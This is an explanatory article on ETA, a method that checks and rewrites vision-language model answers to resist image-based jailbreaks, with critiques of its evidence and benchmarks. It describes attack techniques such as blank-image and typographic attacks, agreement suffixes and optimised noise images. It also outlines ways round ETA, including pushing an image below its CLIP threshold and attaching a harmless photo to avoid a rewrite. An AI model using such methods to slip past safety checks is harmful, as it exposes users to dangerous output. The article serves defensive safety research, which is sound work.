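# ETA (Evaluating Then Aligning): a safety method for vision-language models at inference time

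## Why images get past a language model's safety training

ETA (Evaluating Then Aligning) is a safety method for AI models that read pictures and text together. It scores the picture and the model's first answer, and makes the model rewrite that answer only if both look unsafe. Yi Ding, Bolian Li and Ruqi Zhang of Purdue University introduced it in the paper *ETA* (2024) and presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

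ETA protects vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models with an image encoder attached so that a user can upload a photograph and ask about it. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, often a network of only two layers, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model takes as input. The language model, known as the backbone, receives these visual token embeddings where word vectors normally go, alongside the vectors for the user's question. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product, over its tokens, of P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, image vectors, text vectors). The image therefore affects the probability of every token, including the first few, where a refusal normally begins.

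The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. The CLIP score of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to zero. ETA uses this score to evaluate images.

Developers usually build a VLM in two stages (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025, *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*). They first freeze the encoder and the backbone and train only the connector, until the backbone can caption an image from the converted vectors. They then train the model to answer questions about images, a stage called visual instruction tuning, which also changes the backbone's weights. The backbone has normally had its safety training before both stages, on text alone.

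### Jailbreaks and defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should have prevented. With a VLM, the harmful part of the request can be in the image. Instead of asking how to make a bomb, an attacker can show a photograph of one and ask how to make "this product". *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 28.36% rise in attack success on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, when harmful content moves from the text into the image. Other attacks print the request inside the image or adjust its pixels until the model complies. Attacks can also work without a crafted image. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to openly harmful questions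 raised the jailbreak rate of the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%.

Defences fall into two groups. Fine-tuning defences train the model further on safety examples, such as those in the VLGuard dataset. They work well, but they require collecting the examples and mixing in enough ordinary tasks to keep the model useful. Inference-time defences act while the model answers, without changing its weights. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) sort these by method in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*: some add a safety instruction to the prompt, some push the model's internal activations towards refusal, and some inspect the answer and redo it. ETA is in the last group, as is ECSO, an earlier defence that replaces the image with a caption. ETA inspects answers with a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to give a text a numerical quality score.

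The main metric in this work is the unsafe rate (USR), the fraction of responses that a judge labels unsafe. The judge is a language model, and different papers use different judges, so rates from separate papers are not directly comparable.

### The continuous-embedding hypothesis

A language model has a fixed vocabulary with one vector for each entry, and the backbone read only these vectors during its safety training. The connector, however, can put an image vector anywhere in the same space. Ding and colleagues hypothesise that image vectors are outliers, far from any word, and that refusal behaviour learned on words does not extend to them. Yang and colleagues' measurements in LLaVA-1.5 support the claim about distance. They found image vectors more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors are from one another.

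To test the idea, Ding and colleagues replaced each visual token embedding with the closest word vector in the vocabulary, measured by cosine similarity. This turned the picture into a string of words. Most of it is gibberish, but some words reflect the content of the picture. For example, "weapons" recurs in the string produced from a photograph of knives. They then ran the same questions with the original embeddings and with the replacements, using the SPA-VL Harm test set (265 harmful questions about pictures) and 100 random prompts from VLSafe.

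| Unsafe rate (%) | SPA-VL Harm, original | SPA-VL Harm, replaced | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 15 | 7 |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. On SPA-VL Harm, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 18 fewer unsafe answers out of 265. Still, all four models became safer on both sets, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

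### Is the strangeness of the vectors the cause?

Ding and colleagues overstate the result when they call it direct evidence for their hypothesis, because the replacement moves the vectors onto the vocabulary and also discards most of the picture. A model that can no longer make out what an image shows has less harmful material to work with. When Wei and colleagues covered harmful images with increasing amounts of noise, the jailbreak rate fell as the harmful detail disappeared. A run with randomly chosen words would have helped separate the two effects, but Ding and colleagues compared the original vectors only with nearest-word replacements.

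In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, which pairs malicious questions with harmless pictures, and varied only what accompanied the question. The unsafe rate was 61.53% with the original picture, 56.87% with a blank one and 57.21% with noise added to the picture. It fell to 5.52% with a caption in place of the picture and 1.91% with the question alone. Removing the picture's content barely helped, while removing the image vectors restored nearly all of the backbone's safety. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a blank image raised the rate from 31.80% to 38.51%. Lost detail can therefore hardly explain the 38-point drop that Ding and colleagues saw on VLSafe, but it could account for a good part of the much smaller drop on SPA-VL Harm, where the picture itself may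 show something dangerous.

The VLSafe results also count against the ETA paper's explanation that offensive images turn into harmful words, which the backbone then refuses. VLSafe's pictures are harmless, so they have no harmful words to turn into, yet the drop in points was larger on VLSafe for all four models. The printed examples have a similar problem, since the knives accompany a question about detonating an explosive device in a city, which a safety-trained backbone ought to refuse even without a picture. A simpler explanation that fits both sets of results is that image vectors interfere with the refusal of a harmful question, and word vectors in their place interfere less.

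After the replacement, the backbone receives only word vectors, but LLaVA-1.5-7B still answers unsafely 39.25% of the time on SPA-VL Harm and 40% on VLSafe. If outlying vectors were the only cause, the VLSafe figure should be close to the rate for text alone, which Liu and colleagues put below 2%, though they used a different judge. One possible reason is that each vector is now familiar but the sequence is not, since safety training does not include long runs of gibberish.

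The best support for the hypothesis comes from changing the image–text gap during training. Yang and colleagues trained connectors with an added penalty on the squared distance between image and text vectors. This used no safety data and left the picture's content in place, and it cut unsafe rates by up to 16.3% without hurting general performance. They also found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the gap and the unsafe rate, but this covered only a handful of VLMs and would mean little by itself.

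### Erosion during visual instruction tuning

Another explanation is that visual instruction tuning weakens the safety training in the backbone's weights. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave identical text prompts, with no image, to several VLMs and to their underlying language models. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of a set of unsafe questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is Vicuna after visual instruction tuning, failed to refuse 26.5%. The increase was smaller on plain harmful instructions, from 3.28% to 6.45%. The tuning data explains part of the change. An automatic classifier flagged 247 unsafe examples in it, and removing them and retraining lowered the 26.5% only to 22.5%.

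*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger loss of safety in Llama-2-Chat, a model with heavier safety training. Average attack success on text-only prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after tuning, even though the researchers had filtered unsafe text and images out of the tuning data.

How much erosion matters seems to depend on the backbone and the prompts. Zou and colleagues cite two studies that found minimal safety loss in tuned backbones. The 1.91% that Liu and colleagues measured is consistent with this, because the language model inside LLaVA had already been through visual tuning when it refused nearly every VLSafe question. Erosion cannot explain why a model with the same weights refuses a question but answers it when a blank image is added. It can explain some of the unsafe answers that remain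 without an image, and Ding and colleagues accept it as a second cause, which is why they check the model's answer as well as the image.

### Overlooked danger, or recognised danger without a refusal

Park and colleagues propose a third cause for jailbreaks in which the wording is harmless and all the danger is in the image. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the item in the image, using one set of pictures of ordinary objects such as chairs and another of weapons and explosives. The model gave little attention (the weight it puts on each part of its input) to the object, and its internal activations for the two sets were hard to tell apart. Adding a short text description of the picture changed this, but adding a safety instruction to the prompt did not. The description worked better with the picture than without it, so the image vectors carried usable information that the model had made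 little use of. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a paper from outside safety research, offers a compatible account. It finds that visual features survive inside VLMs but that the language model uses them late in its computation.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds. Zou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a VLM's activations to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Accuracy was about 90% for text and about 65% for requests with images, and a classifier trained on text labeled roughly 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. They conclude that images make the model represent a request as safer than it is. They also call the replacement test in the ETA paper promising, but note that it does not explain how images alter these activations.

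Wei and colleagues object that such results rest on requests whose harm is visible only in the picture. With openly harmful text, they found that refused, jailbroken and benign requests formed three clearly separate groups, and that many jailbroken answers contained safety warnings. They argue that the model detects the harm but still fails to refuse. Both accounts may be right, each for its own kind of prompt. This matters for a defence like ETA because an outside check on the picture gives the backbone new information when the harm is only in the picture, but when the text is openly harmful, the backbone already has that information and has to be steered towards refusing.

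Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released in 2023 and 2024. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider and newer range of VLMs by attaching the same blank image to requests, with no defence in place. Attack success rose by 33 points on Pixtral-12B and by 39 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as the older work would predict. Three of four commercial models instead complied with fewer harmful requests, but their refusal rates on harmless questions that sound sensitive also rose by between 23 and 51 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that anyone can run without a company's filter, showed a similar jump in refusals of harmless questions, while two other open models hardly reacted.

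A blank image can make one VLM refuse less often and another refuse more often, and Zhang and colleagues found no label that predicts which will happen. The continuous-embedding hypothesis fits LLaVA-1.5 and its contemporaries, which Ding and colleagues used to test it, better than it fits VLMs in general.

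## How ETA checks an answer and rewrites it

If both checks indicate danger, ETA discards the VLM's first answer and has the VLM write a new one from a fixed opening. ETA chooses each sentence of the new answer from several candidates. If either check does not indicate danger, the user receives the first answer unchanged.

In one example from Ding and colleagues, a request includes a picture and asks how a notorious thief would outsmart car alarms. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B lists methods, starting with wearing a mask. The steps below show how ETA handles this request, using invented scores.

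### Checking the image

The pre-generation evaluator compares the image with one fixed sentence: "The image contains unsafe/porn/violent/political/physically harmful/illegal/private content." This gives a CLIP score, S_pre, and ETA flags the image if S_pre is 0.16 or higher. This check does not use the user's question. In the example, the picture scores 0.19, so ETA flags it.

CLIP scores occupy only a small part of the range of a cosine, which can go up to 1, so a threshold of 0.16 is not as low as it looks. The score comes from *CLIPScore* (2021), a paper about grading image captions. Raw values generally run from about zero to about 0.4, according to a passage from it quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023). *CLIPScore* multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them out, but ETA does not. *CLIPScore* also warns that larger CLIP models could produce a different range of values. Anyone who replaces ETA's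 CLIP model, or rewords the sentence, would therefore need to choose the threshold again.

CLIP turns the whole sentence into a single vector, so ETA has no separate score for each kind of harm. It scores a picture of a gun by its similarity to a sentence that also mentions pornography, politics and privacy.

To choose the threshold, Ding and colleagues scored 100 random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 100 harmful images from MM-SafetyBench, a set of image-based attacks. The scores of the two groups separated clearly. However, MM-SafetyBench is also one of the benchmarks they use to test ETA. The 100 images are a small share of its 1,680 test cases, but the cases have a common style. In the version used to test ETA, the pictures come from an image generator and have harmful words underneath. Some of the separation may come from the difference between ordinary photographs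 and captioned artificial images, which would not help ETA recognize a photograph of something dangerous. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardAlign* that the scores of safe and unsafe images overlap on the more complex pictures in SPA-VL.

### Checking the answer

The post-generation evaluator is ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built from an 8-billion-parameter language model. It reads a prompt and an answer and predicts 19 separate ratings, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network, the gating layer, reads only the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum:

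R = Σₖ gₖ(prompt) · rₖ(prompt, answer)

Here gₖ is the weight of rating k, and rₖ is that rating corrected for the tendency of longer answers to score higher. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt is likely to lead to an unsafe answer, and little when a user wants help with a math problem.

This design can fail on image-based jailbreaks because the reward model cannot process images. Suppose the text asks only for details to fill in a numbered list, and the image contains the list's heading, which is about evading the police. The request looks innocent from the text alone, so the reward model may score a refusal lower than a harmful reply.

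Ding and colleagues get around this by giving the reward model the same generic request every time instead of the user's question. The request asks for a response "without any safety issues" and explains how to grade it. Instructions for harmful, sexual, violent or illegal activities should score low, and a refusal that comes with helpful advice should score high. A reply of a single word, phrase or number should also score high, presumably so that ordinary answers about pictures, such as the number of dogs in a photograph, aren't marked down for not fitting the generic request.

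The gating layer's only input is the prompt, which is now always the same, so the 19 weights are identical for every answer that ETA checks. Because the prompt is explicitly about safety, it should also produce a large weight for safety if the gating layer works as intended.

The reward model's scores separate harmful from harmless responses better when it receives the generic request instead of the real question. Ding and colleagues compared the two sets of scores on MM-SafetyBench using the KL divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It was 0.07 with the real question and 0.21 with the generic request. Even 0.21 is small, so the scores of harmful and harmless responses still overlap.

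ETA flags the answer if its score, S_post, is 0.06 or lower. In the example, the list of ways to beat a car alarm scores 0.03, so ETA flags it. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the inner workings of reward models, found that ArmoRM's scores for a better and a worse answer typically differ by only 0.02 to 0.10.

The scores are so close together that small changes in either threshold have large effects. Ding and colleagues tried nearby values with LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL Harm, where the chosen thresholds gave an unsafe rate of 16.98%. Raising the image threshold from 0.16 to 0.18 increased the unsafe rate to 29.05%, and lowering the answer threshold from 0.06 to 0.04 increased it to 32.08%. A developer who wants more protection can lower the image threshold or raise the answer threshold, with some loss of ordinary performance.

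Withholding the question also means the reward model can miss answers that are harmful only in context. If a user shows a picture of several chemicals and asks which would be best for poisoning somebody, the harmful answer may be a single word. The reward model would receive that word without the picture or the question, along with an instruction to score single words highly.

### Why both checks must flag

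Ding and colleagues also tested other rules, including rewriting when either evaluator raised a flag, and judged that requiring both flags best balanced safety and usefulness.

The benefit is clearest with harmless questions about disturbing pictures. In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows a car being used as a weapon and the user asks how to prevent such crimes. The first evaluator may well flag the image, but the second does not flag an answer about policing and public awareness, so the user gets the original answer. Similarly, ETA keeps an awkward but harmless reply about a holiday photograph even if the reward model gives it a low score.

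Because ETA rewrites an answer only when both evaluators flag a problem, a miss by either one lets an unsafe answer through. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator catches 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would wrongly flag 0.25% of harmless cases but would catch 81% of unsafe ones.

The rule can also miss harmful answers when an openly harmful question is paired with a harmless picture. If the picture scores below 0.16, ETA returns the VLM's answer no matter how low the reward model scores it. LLaVA-1.5-7B did badly on such pairs in the VLSafe tests by Liu and colleagues.

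ETA is more likely to rewrite an answer when the same question comes without an image, because it has no image to score and a flag from the reward model is enough. A user could therefore attach an innocuous photograph to a harmful request and avoid a rewrite that the text alone would have triggered.

### The safety prefix

In the car-alarm example, both evaluators flagged a problem, so ETA discards the list of methods. The VLM receives the same picture and question again, but must continue from the words "As an AI assistant,". Since each token depends on the ones before it, this opening makes a cautious continuation more likely. Ding and colleagues call this step shallow alignment.

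The name refers to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which examines how much the opening of an answer matters. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have had no safety training. When they forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary writing.

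Qi and colleagues argue that safety training uses this pattern as a shortcut. They call a model's safety alignment shallow if training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of its answers, just enough to produce a basic refusal. To test this, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. They also forced safety-trained models to start their answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

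Their explanation is based on how developers train models. People who write example answers do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so training does not penalize what it would write after one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current language models as shallow.

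Shallow alignment explains why a short prefix helps but is not enough. The prefix starts the VLM's response safely, but safety training has had little effect on what comes several sentences later. Ding and colleagues found that a VLM given only the prefix often refused at first and then supplied the harmful content after a word such as "However". For example, when a user asked about exploiting the driver's license system, LLaVA-1.5-7B declined to encourage illegal activities and then described forgery and bribery. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention to the prefix fading as the response gets longer.

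ETA's prefix, "As an AI assistant," is also weaker than the ones Qi and colleagues used, because it is not a refusal. The VLM can continue with a refusal, safe advice, or a harmful answer. Ding and colleagues prefer it to "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" because they find the resulting answers more helpful. On the car-alarm request, "I'm sorry" led to a plain refusal, while "As an AI assistant" led to a refusal followed by tips for protecting a car. They illustrate the comparison with only two requests, which is weak evidence that the prefix gives more helpful answers in general.

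The answer that began with "I cannot" is more worrying because, after declining to give specific methods, it described general tactics that skilled thieves might use. ETA's full rewriting procedure was running, so choosing among candidate sentences does not always prevent an answer from becoming harmful after a refusal.

### Choosing the answer sentence by sentence

After the prefix, ETA builds the answer by sentence-level best-of-N, which Ding and colleagues call deep alignment. The VLM writes N = 5 candidates for the next sentence, each continuing from the text accepted so far. ETA scores all five, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats until the answer is finished.

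Ordinary best-of-N would write five complete answers and keep the best, while ETA chooses among five candidates for each sentence. Both methods produce about 50 sentences for a ten-sentence answer, but ETA can reject a sentence that begins with "However" before the VLM continues from it. ETA also works in sentences because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, and Ding and colleagues report that both CLIP and the reward model are more accurate on sentence-level inputs.

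The score for a candidate at sentence i has two parts:

S = α · S_u + S_post

S_u is the CLIP score of the image and the candidate sentence. It measures how well the sentence relates to the image, which the reward model cannot do. S_post is the reward model's score for the whole answer so far, including the candidate, in the same safety-specific format as before. A sentence that turns a safe answer into a harmful one can therefore lower S_post.

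The factor α sets how much weight ETA gives to relevance to the picture. For the first sentence α is 0, so ETA chooses on the reward model's score alone. For each later sentence it is 1/i, where i is the sentence's position in the answer, so it is 1/2 for the second sentence and 1/3 for the third. Ding and colleagues reduce α this way to guard against harmful content later in the answer.

Suppose that in the car-alarm example, the VLM's first sentence declines to help a thief. Candidate A for the second sentence offers to explain how owners can protect their cars. Candidate B describes what the man in the picture is doing to the lock. B matches the picture better, but the reward model scores A higher. The values below are invented.

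| Candidate for sentence 2 | CLIP score (S_u) | Reward score (S_post) | Total with α = 1/2 | Total with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to protect a car | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B: what the thief is doing | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

With ETA's setting of α = 1/2, A wins by 0.01. If relevance had its full weight, B would win. The two tie at α = 0.625, where B's advantage of 0.08 in relevance, once multiplied by α, offsets its disadvantage of 0.05 in reward. At the fifth sentence, where α is 1/5, the same scores would give A a larger lead, 0.14 to 0.106.

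The example also shows a tension in how ETA uses CLIP. The first check treats a close match between the image and a list of harms as a warning, but the rewriting step favours new sentences that closely match the same image. If the image shows something dangerous, a sentence about the danger may score well on relevance whether it warns the user or gives instructions, and only the reward model's score can distinguish the two.

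ETA relies on ArmoRM both to detect an unsafe answer and to choose its replacement. If the reward model systematically overrates some kind of harmful text, ETA is less likely to flag that text in a first answer and more likely to select it in a rewrite.

Once ETA accepts a sentence, it cannot go back and replace it, so every later candidate has to continue from that sentence, even if all five continuations are poor. ETA keeps the highest-scoring candidate without requiring a minimum score, and it does not compare the finished answer with the 0.06 threshold. If every candidate for a sentence is harmful, the user still receives one of them in the answer.

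## Results against image-based jailbreaks

Ding and colleagues tested ETA on seven VLMs with five image-based tests, and it lowered the unsafe rate in all 35 combinations. It outperformed ECSO, the earlier defence, less consistently. ETA had its largest effects on attacks that combine an image with a trick in the text.

### The tests, the judge and ECSO

Besides SPA-VL Harm, the image tests include MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 categories of harm and has no openly harmful text in its prompts. FigStep images show harmful text on a plain white background, and the accompanying prompts request steps to carry it out. AdvBench has harmful requests in text only. The ETA paper lists 520 items for FigStep and 500 for AdvBench, but it seems to have swapped them, because the unsafe rates correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 500 for FigStep and 520 for AdvBench.

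Ding and colleagues also ran harder versions of FigStep and AdvBench, in which a suffix, a short instruction at the end of the prompt, tells the VLM to begin its answer with words of agreement. The fifth image test pairs this suffix with a noise image. An earlier research team had optimised the image's pixels to make VLMs comply, with no limit on how far they could change. The paper does not give the number of prompts in this test, but every score is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests 40.

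The judge is MD-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to label answers as safe or unsafe. Ding and colleagues chose it because it was more accurate on safety evaluation datasets than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama Guard. MD-Judge takes only text as input, so it labels answers without the image.

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") also starts from the VLM's ordinary answer. The VLM then checks its own answer for harm. If it flags the answer, it writes a caption for the image and answers again with the caption in place of the image. According to the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), the aim is to reactivate the language model's safety training by turning the image into text.

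| Unsafe rate (%) | 7B, no defence | 7B, ECSO | 7B, ETA | 13B, no defence | 13B, ECSO | 13B, ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 46.04 | 23.40 | 16.98 | 40.75 | 15.47 | 15.09 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.46 | 15.89 | 15.83 | 41.01 | 13.81 | 11.67 |
| FigStep | 58.60 | 37.40 | 7.80 | 61.60 | 15.00 | 22.60 |
| FigStep with suffix | 62.00 | 59.00 | 22.60 | 66.40 | 37.20 | 20.80 |
| Noise image with suffix | 97.50 | 95.00 | 22.50 | 100.00 | 95.00 | 12.50 |
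| AdvBench (text only) | 10.77 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.77 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 98.85 | 90.19 | 2.31 | 96.92 | 86.35 | 1.92 |

The table shows results for the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Ding and colleagues compared ETA with ECSO on these and two other VLMs. On the five image tests, ETA had the lower unsafe rate in 18 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was a single answer in two of them (SPA-VL Harm with the 13B model and MM-SafetyBench with the 7B model). The two defences tied in one of the other two comparisons.

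On plain FigStep with the 13B model, ECSO left fewer unsafe answers than ETA, 75 out of 500 compared with 113. The ETA paper's statement that ETA does significantly better than ECSO "across all benchmarks" is therefore wrong. Ding and colleagues do not explain this result. ETA's image check depends only on the image, so it flags the same FigStep pictures for both sizes of LLaVA. The rise in ETA's rate of unsafe answers from 7.8% on the smaller model to 22.6% on the larger one probably comes from the answer check or the rewriting.

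ETA also lowered the unsafe rate of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which had already had safety training with images. The rate fell from 7.17% to 2.64% on SPA-VL Harm, from 19.17% to 3.99% on MM-SafetyBench and from 41.6% to 8.2% on FigStep. On FigStep with the suffix, it fell from 44.0% to 3.2%. On noise images, the rate fell from 15.0% to 7.5%, which is probably only three fewer unsafe answers.

### The 87.5% reduction

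The ETA paper's abstract reports that ETA reduces the unsafe rate by 87.5% in "cross-modality attacks". This figure comes from one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and one attack, the noise-image test, where the unsafe rate fell from 100% to 12.5%. If the test had 40 prompts, unsafe answers fell from 40 to 5. With so few prompts, the unsafe rate with ETA on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%.

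The image may also have contributed little to the attack. On AdvBench, which has no images, adding the suffix raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 10.77% to 98.85%. The same suffix could account for nearly all the unsafe answers in the noise-image test. Ding and colleagues do not report results for the noise image without the suffix.

The suffix would also explain why ECSO did so badly. ECSO replaces the image with a caption but leaves the suffix in the prompt, so the VLM still has an instruction to begin by agreeing. ETA starts the VLM's response with a safety prefix in place of the words of agreement. The result is good evidence that ETA can defeat this kind of suffix, but much weaker evidence that it can defeat optimised images.

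This result may also depend on a single CLIP score, which is another reason for caution. ETA rewrote most of these answers, so the noise image's score must have reached the 0.16 threshold. Ding and colleagues describe a single noise image. If every prompt used it, an image that scored just below the threshold would have left the VLM with no protection.

### What each rewriting step adds

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the rewriting procedure and retested LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. GPT-4-Turbo also gave the answers a "helpful score" from 1 to 10.

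| Rewriting method | Unsafe rate (%) | Unsafe answers out of 265 | Helpful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04 | 122 | 7.64 |
| Sentence search only | 32.08 | 85 | 8.10 |
| Safety prefix only | 30.94 | 82 | 8.25 |
| Prefix and search by reward score alone | 16.60 | 44 | 8.38 |
| Full ETA | 16.98 | 45 | 8.50 |

The search alone prevented 37 unsafe answers, and the prefix alone prevented 40. Together they prevented 77, the sum of the two. This suggests that the steps fix different failures, which would make sense if the prefix mainly affects how an answer begins and the search affects what follows. Each step alone removed about a third of the unsafe answers, so Ding and colleagues understate the effect when they say that either one improves safety "only slightly".

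Adding the CLIP relevance score to the search raised the helpful score by 0.12 and led to one more unsafe answer. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo was also instructed to consider harmlessness when assigning the helpful score, so some of the rise from 7.64 to 8.50 may reflect the safer answers.

Full ETA still left 45 unsafe answers, some of them because it rewrites an answer only when both checks flag a problem. The number fell to 35 when Ding and colleagues used only the answer check, and to 33 when they used only the image check. So each check seems to block about ten useful rewrites by missing something the other catches. Rewriting after a flag from either check still left 31 unsafe answers. In those cases, either both checks missed the danger or the rewrite was itself unsafe.

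### Better judging or better rewriting?

ETA differs from ECSO in how it detects unsafe answers and how it replaces them. To separate the effects of these differences, Ding and colleagues built a hybrid that uses ECSO's self-evaluation to decide which answers to rewrite and ETA's procedure to rewrite them. On the noise-image test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe rate was 95.0% with ECSO, 25.0% with the hybrid and 22.5% with full ETA. On InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, the corresponding rates were 95.0%, 32.5% and 25.0%.

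Most of the improvement on this attack therefore comes from ETA's rewriting. If there were 40 prompts, ETA's evaluators made a difference of one answer on the first model and three on the second. The hybrid rewrites only the answers that the VLM itself judges harmful, so its results also show that the VLMs could recognise most of their own unsafe answers here. ECSO's weakness in this test was how it handled answers after the VLM had judged them harmful.

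Self-evaluation can fail on other inputs. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that ECSO did not improve results on a test of multi-image questions, and attributed this to the model's limited ability to assess its own answers in complex situations. ETA's separate evaluators might have a larger advantage on such questions, but the hybrid experiment tested only the noise-image attack.

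### How reliable are the unsafe rates?

The ETA paper reports a second safety metric, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains one of a list of typical refusal phrases. ETA's safety prefix contains one of these phrases, "as an ai", so every answer that ETA rewrites counts as a refusal, whatever comes after the prefix.

The effect is visible on FigStep with the suffix. For LLaVA-1.5-13B with ETA, the phrase list gives a success rate of 6.8%, or 34 answers, while MD-Judge labelled 104 answers unsafe. At least 70 answers therefore contained both a refusal phrase and content that MD-Judge labelled unsafe. Because the metric favours ETA by construction, these results can't confirm ETA's superior performance, although Ding and colleagues say they do. Ding and colleagues also warn that phrase matching is inaccurate, and they keep these results in an appendix.

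MD-Judge is a better measure, but it could favour ETA in a subtler way. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models has become very hard to evaluate. In one of their examples, a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while remaining weak on the prompts that the judge gets wrong. ETA repeatedly chooses the sentence that a reward model rates safest, and MD-Judge, another language model, then grades the result. The two models have different base models and training, so their mistakes may not overlap much. Human ratings of a sample of ETA's answers would help settle this, but the ETA paper reports none for its unsafe rates.

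A bigger gap is that Ding and colleagues report no tests against attacks designed to get past ETA. Anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker who knows how ETA works could adjust an image's pixels until its CLIP score falls below 0.16, and ETA would then not rewrite the response. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of several defences for language models overestimated their robustness.

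Newer attacks that disguise the content of an image could have a similar effect. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, tested 15 defences, including ECSO and fine-tuning on VLGuard but not ETA. One of the attacks they used, MML, transforms or encrypts the harmful request so that the VLM has to decode it. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 56.60% with no defence and 56.27% with LlavaGuard, which screens the input. ECSO reduced the rate to 27.47%, and MLLM-Protector, which checks the answer and then detoxifies it, reduced it to 0.27%.

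ETA's answer check might also catch the answers MML elicits, but that would not help if the disguised image got past CLIP. This is conjecture and has not been tested directly. Input screening can work against MML, since QGuard, another input filter, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.13%.

Jia and colleagues also count successes more strictly than Ding and colleagues do. An answer counts only if it is harmful, does what the user asked and is reasonably detailed. By that standard, plain FigStep succeeded only 9.67% of the time on undefended GPT-4o, so it is a fairly easy test for a VLM of that kind.

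In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) adapted ETA to a different task, judging whether images break written rules such as food-safety codes. The adapted version scored below their own method in all four domains.

### GuardAlign's criticisms

GuardAlign, the defence from Zhu and colleagues, is a direct response to ETA. It changes the input instead of checking and rewriting the answer. It first divides the image into patches and compares them with sets of questions about eight kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and pornography. The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections of weighted points. Matching a patch to a question costs less when their CLIP vectors are more similar. The score of patch m is

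d(m) = Σᵢ Σₙ Tᵢ(m, n) · (1 − cos(m, n))

where i runs over the kinds of unsafe content, n runs over the questions for each kind, and Tᵢ(m, n) is the share of weight that the cheapest matching assigns to that pair. GuardAlign blanks out every patch that scores 0.42 or less. It then adds a safety prefix to the prompt and increases the attention that the VLM's middle layers give to it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the CLIP scores of safe and unsafe images overlap because ETA scores each image as a whole, mixing the dangerous part with everything around it. ETA's own results support this criticism to some extent, since dropping the image check prevented about ten more unsafe answers. In the GuardAlign experiments, optimal transport separated safe from unsafe patches much better than plain cosine similarity did, with a KL divergence of 12.49 versus 1.12. The GuardAlign paper also includes a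 proof that optimal transport can never do worse, but the proof is faulty because it treats an upper limit on the cosine method's error as a lower limit.

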